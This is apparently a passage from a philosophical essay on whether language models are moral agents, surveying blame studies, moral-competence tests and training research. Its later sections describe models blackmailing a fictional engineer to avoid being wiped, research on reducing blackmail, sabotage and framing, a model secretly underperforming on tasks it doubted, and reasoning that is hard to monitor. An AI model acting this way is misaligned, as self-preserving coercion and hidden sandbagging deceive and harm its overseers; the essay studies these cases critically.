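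Blaming a machine can reduce how much people blame the humans involved. Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* varied how large a part an AI played in a legal decision. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with low AI involvement to 3.87 with high involvement, while their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

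In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a human more responsible when her teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people may assign an AI more responsibility as it does more of the work and still think it takes over less of the responsibility than a human colleague would.

These ratings are hard to connect with Semler's two statuses, because someone who rates an AI as responsible might mean that it caused the harm, that it did wrong or that it deserves resentment. Noh's finding still suggests that the ordinary idea of a moral agent doesn't include consciousness, though ordinary people could be mistaken about what moral agency requires.

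People may also blame machines because it is easy. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that an AI doesn't suffer from criticism and punishment as a person does, so accusers can worry less about harming an innocent party. In court, though, the injured person may have to bear the loss if the AI's share of the fault doesn't pass to the company that made or deployed it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and can't assign some of it to the AI.

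## How current language models measure up

If you ask a chatbot whether a carer may read a resident's letters, it will probably say no, explain that the letters are private, and add that the same goes for telephone calls. A colleague of Omar's who gave this answer would have shown several of the abilities that Hills requires for moral understanding. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence because its training included an enormous amount of discussion about privacy, and a system that merely reproduced what people usually say would answer in much the same way.

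### Imitating moral talk

Fluent speech used to be good evidence of a mind. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Descartes thought that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Until recently, only people could do this. Now that language models can too, the review warns against "linguistic pareidolia", seeing a mind in sentences as we see faces in clouds. An impression of a mind can still be correct, so the warning doesn't show that models lack minds, but it does mean that we need evidence other than fluency.

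In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others published a roadmap in *Nature* for gathering such evidence about morality. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). They think competence would be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well, for instance if hospitals let it allocate organs for transplant. Competence in this sense is roughly responsiveness to moral reasons. It doesn't include autonomy or consciousness, so on many accounts a model could have it and still not be a moral agent.

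*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that the roadmap calls the problem of imitation the "facsimile problem". Models have effectively memorised the moral questions that experts devised for humans, along with what people have written about the answers. May and his colleagues therefore want questions that no model has seen and that a model will get wrong if it guesses what people want to hear. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a complicated family tree. A model that only matched it to familiar cases might condemn incest even if nobody in the story had committed it.

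Models can also be brittle, giving very different answers after small changes to a question. The roadmap cites research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers should therefore repeat each scenario in several wordings and formats. They should also change the facts, as in the case of Amira and Ben. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning his surprise party, so a competent model's answer would change with that fact. It would not change with the day of the week, which makes no moral difference.

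The last problem May and his colleagues raise is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life. They don't think a clever test can solve it, and suggest that we may need a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. This variation matters a great deal to anyone deploying a model around the world, but less to whether the model is a moral agent, because an agent can respond to moral reasons without sharing our values. Fischer and Ravizza require only that an outsider who knows the agent's values can make sense of its responses.

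May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. But his main complaint is that people talk of AI's "moral expertise" when nobody has the tests to establish it. Without those tests, it is also hard to be confident that the systems lack competence.

### Semler's verdict in January 2025

Semler concluded that existing AI systems had only a minimal level of the moral competence that a moral agent needs, even setting aside her argument that they had no mental states. She credited them with some moral sensitivity, since chatbots often detected harmful or offensive language and ChatGPT had done well on tests of emotional awareness. But she attributed these results to the preferences of the human raters who helped train them.

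Researchers at Microsoft gave language models the Defining Issues Test, which draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages. Participants read a dilemma, say what should happen, rate a list of considerations and choose the four most important. GPT-4 scored like a graduate student, while ChatGPT, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 scored like average adults. Semler replies that the researchers' new dilemmas resembled well-known ones and that the training data probably contained a lot of material on Kohlberg. She also points out that a model can rate a consideration as important even if it played no part in the model's decision.

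People, too, often make up reasons after the fact. We trust their test results more because we also see how they treat their neighbours and colleagues, whereas GPT-4 mostly answered questions.

To assess moral understanding, Semler looked at whether models could apply what they knew to new cases. Guilherme Almeida and colleagues ran experiments from moral psychology and law on language models, and the models' answers correlated well with people's but differed in systematic ways. In another study, models that had answered difficult questions correctly often gave up the right answer when a user raised a bad objection. If a bad argument can make someone stop believing that theft is wrong, they probably don't understand very well why it is wrong.

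The rest of Semler's evidence was mostly about reasoning in general. To complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model must work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother was. Models often failed at the second step. When researchers gave models longer numbers to multiply, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero. OpenAI had just released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Semler cited studies in which o1 still did worse when the correct answer was an improbable string of words, and struggled with longer planning problems.

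Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, and the argument from general reasoning is the most outdated. Current models routinely handle much longer chains of reasoning than those GPT-4 failed at, so we can't conclude that they lack moral understanding on the grounds that they can't reason. But their reasoning doesn't show that they have moral understanding either, since a careful burglar also reasons very well.

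Semler's point that a stated reason may not be the real one applies to any model, however capable. Her point about human raters depends on how developers train their models, and some developers have changed their methods.

Keshet thinks that no improvement in reasoning of this kind would help. A reasoning model may write out several candidate answers and keep the most common one, which he regards as statistical selection and not as weighing reasons. He is right about the counting itself, but a jury that decides by majority vote also counts, and each juror may have weighed the evidence before voting. To tell whether the model weighed reasons, we would have to look at how it arrived at each candidate.

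### When only the wording changes

*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, preprint of a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared the responses of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models sometimes gave advice and sometimes played a research participant. They were more altruistic than people in social dilemmas, which typically set a person's own interests against the group's. In moral dilemmas, they preferred doing nothing even more strongly than people did.

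A second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed the preference for inaction. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change a model's decision even though the physical action stayed the same. For example, such a model might say no when asked whether you should report a colleague who steals from residents, and no again when asked whether you should keep quiet about it.

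The preference for inaction isn't clearly a mistake. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and an outsider could understand an agent that gave this distinction a lot of weight. But no plausible moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether the answer to a question is "yes" or "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a similar fault: moral verdicts shifted when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model that does this is a little like Edwina, who helps Edward only if he is wearing the right cap.

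These experiments test whether a model recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern. They can't show that it recognises no moral reasons, because a slight bias towards answering "no" could change close decisions without affecting clear ones. The results also come from older models, and GPT-4o was an exception, which suggests that a language model needn't have this fault.

A model's ranking of values should also be consistent. If it puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness, it should put honesty above politeness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses this requirement, called transitivity, as a test of moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also looks for structural conditions that any competent agent would meet, so that it doesn't have to use human answers as the standard. It argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites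 for coherent alignment.

People's rankings are sometimes circular too, so an occasional inconsistency wouldn't disqualify a model. A consistent ranking also need not reflect moral values, since a burglar can consistently rank what to steal. If a model ranked moral values consistently, that would be evidence that its values were stable, but we would still have to find out whether it acted on them.

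### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence and found that most use scenarios that already highlight the morally important features. A model can do well on these without moral sensitivity, the first of Semler's three abilities. A carer uses this ability when she reads through a day's notes and spots for herself that Mr Lee has stopped eating since his daughter's last visit.

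Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, propose scoring a model on each stage of a judgement. The model must identify the relevant features, decide how much each one matters, say what moral reason each one gives, and combine them into a verdict. It must also recognise when it needs more information. If Ben says he needs £700 for rent, for example, a good adviser might ask whether he has already borrowed it from someone else. Scoring each stage separately would distinguish a model that overlooks the theft from one that notices it but gives it too little weight, though both might give Amira £500.

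In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), researchers made morally irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to list the moral features. The changes affected how many features the models listed but had little effect on what the lists meant. For instance, a model might list "harm to the patient" in one version of a case, but list pain and distress separately in another. The researchers conclude that irrelevant detail mostly affects the format of an answer, not its moral content, and they are optimistic about models' moral competence.

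This is good evidence that current models can identify moral features when asked, but Semler requires a sensitive agent to notice them without being asked. Listing a feature also doesn't show that the model would count it as a reason, since a psychopath might list moral features very well without treating any of them as reasons.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

Anthropic has studied what models do when acting morally would interfere with a task. In one fictional scenario, an AI working for a company learns from the company's emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In one model's written reasoning, the AI acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but decides to go ahead because being wiped would stop it from pursuing its main goal.

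The model appears to have recognised a moral reason and not acted on it, like Thomas when he stayed at home to watch his film. It may also have been continuing the scenario as if it were a thriller. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that a model whose safety training doesn't cover such a situation falls back on what it learned from stories about AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

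To find out what kind of training would help, the researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different texts. They measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate across these three tests.

| Extra training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
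| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason more about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, although they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI also explained its behaviour in ethical terms helped much more. Examples of advice to users worked as well as 28 times as much text about the AI's own dilemmas, even though the user was always the one tempted to break a rule or get round someone's supervision.

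The model learned to explain, in advice, why somebody else shouldn't do such things, and it then refrained from doing them itself. This looks like the fourth ability on Hills's list, drawing the matching conclusion in a similar case, and the model showed it in what it did as well as what it said. Omar couldn't have done this with his rulebook. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

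By contrast, training models on dilemmas similar to those in the test sometimes did little to improve their behavior in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods.

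It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution better. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the conclusions or conveyed a more definite character. In the dilemma experiments, the researchers got the more thoughtful answers by first instructing the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model might have learned to be that sort of character without grasping why deception is wrong. An experiment that paired the same good conduct with equally long but irrelevant reasons would help settle this.

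The model's explanations after training also leave room for doubt. Its reasoning about whether to blackmail Kyle includes the moral reasons that doing so would violate his privacy and manipulate him with threats, but it also includes the need to demonstrate that it will accept legitimate oversight. Someone who refrains from blackmail in order to seem trustworthy is closer to the man who keeps his sexist joke to himself. We could tell which reason mattered by testing the model in a situation where blackmail would win its supervisors' approval.

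The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which specifically addressed blackmail. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. But these models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could know a great deal about Claude's values without treating them as its own, just as Marta knew that Marta was going out with COVID-19 but didn't realise that she was Marta.

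Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models and don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey was less encouraging about Anthropic's efforts in general, reporting that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

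Many people are scrupulous at work and dishonest about their taxes, and they are still moral agents, because they know that tax fraud is wrong or could easily come to see it. If a model behaves badly outside the contexts of its training, we need to know whether it fails to recognize the moral reason against what it is doing or recognizes that reason and doesn't act on it. Only a failure to recognize the reason would suggest that the model lacks the understanding a moral agent needs.

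### Reasons that a model doesn't write down

Researchers often try to answer such questions by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less useful. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to directly monitor what happens inside a model. If researchers could find the internal state that represents Kyle's privacy, they could suppress it and see whether the model became more likely to blackmail him. If it did, that would be much better evidence that privacy was its reason for refraining than anything the model wrote.

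We need evidence of this kind even when a model seems to have a conscience. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did weaker work on some tasks without saying so, and that this tended to accompany ethical doubts about the tasks. A person who thought a job was wrong might also do it badly on purpose. But training might have produced both the model's doubts and its poor work, without either causing the other. Or the model might express doubts and put in less effort because reluctant people do so in the texts it learned from.

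One way to find out would be to keep the work the same and change only the fact that makes it objectionable. Suppose a model does poor work on a program that tracks people's movements, and the reason it gives is that the program would let an employer spy on staff. If it works properly when told that the people being tracked are lost hikers who have asked for rescue, and poorly again when told that the hikers never agreed, its effort depends on something like consent. If it works poorly whenever the word "tracking" appears, it is making the same mistake as the agent that reacted to the word "stole".

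Even a model that passed this test would be at fault. An employee who objects to writing a program that spies on her colleagues can refuse. If she instead pretends to do her best and hands in something that doesn't work, she deceives people who are relying on her. Her fault is that she has responded to one moral reason and neglected another, and only an agent capable of responding to moral reasons could have that fault.
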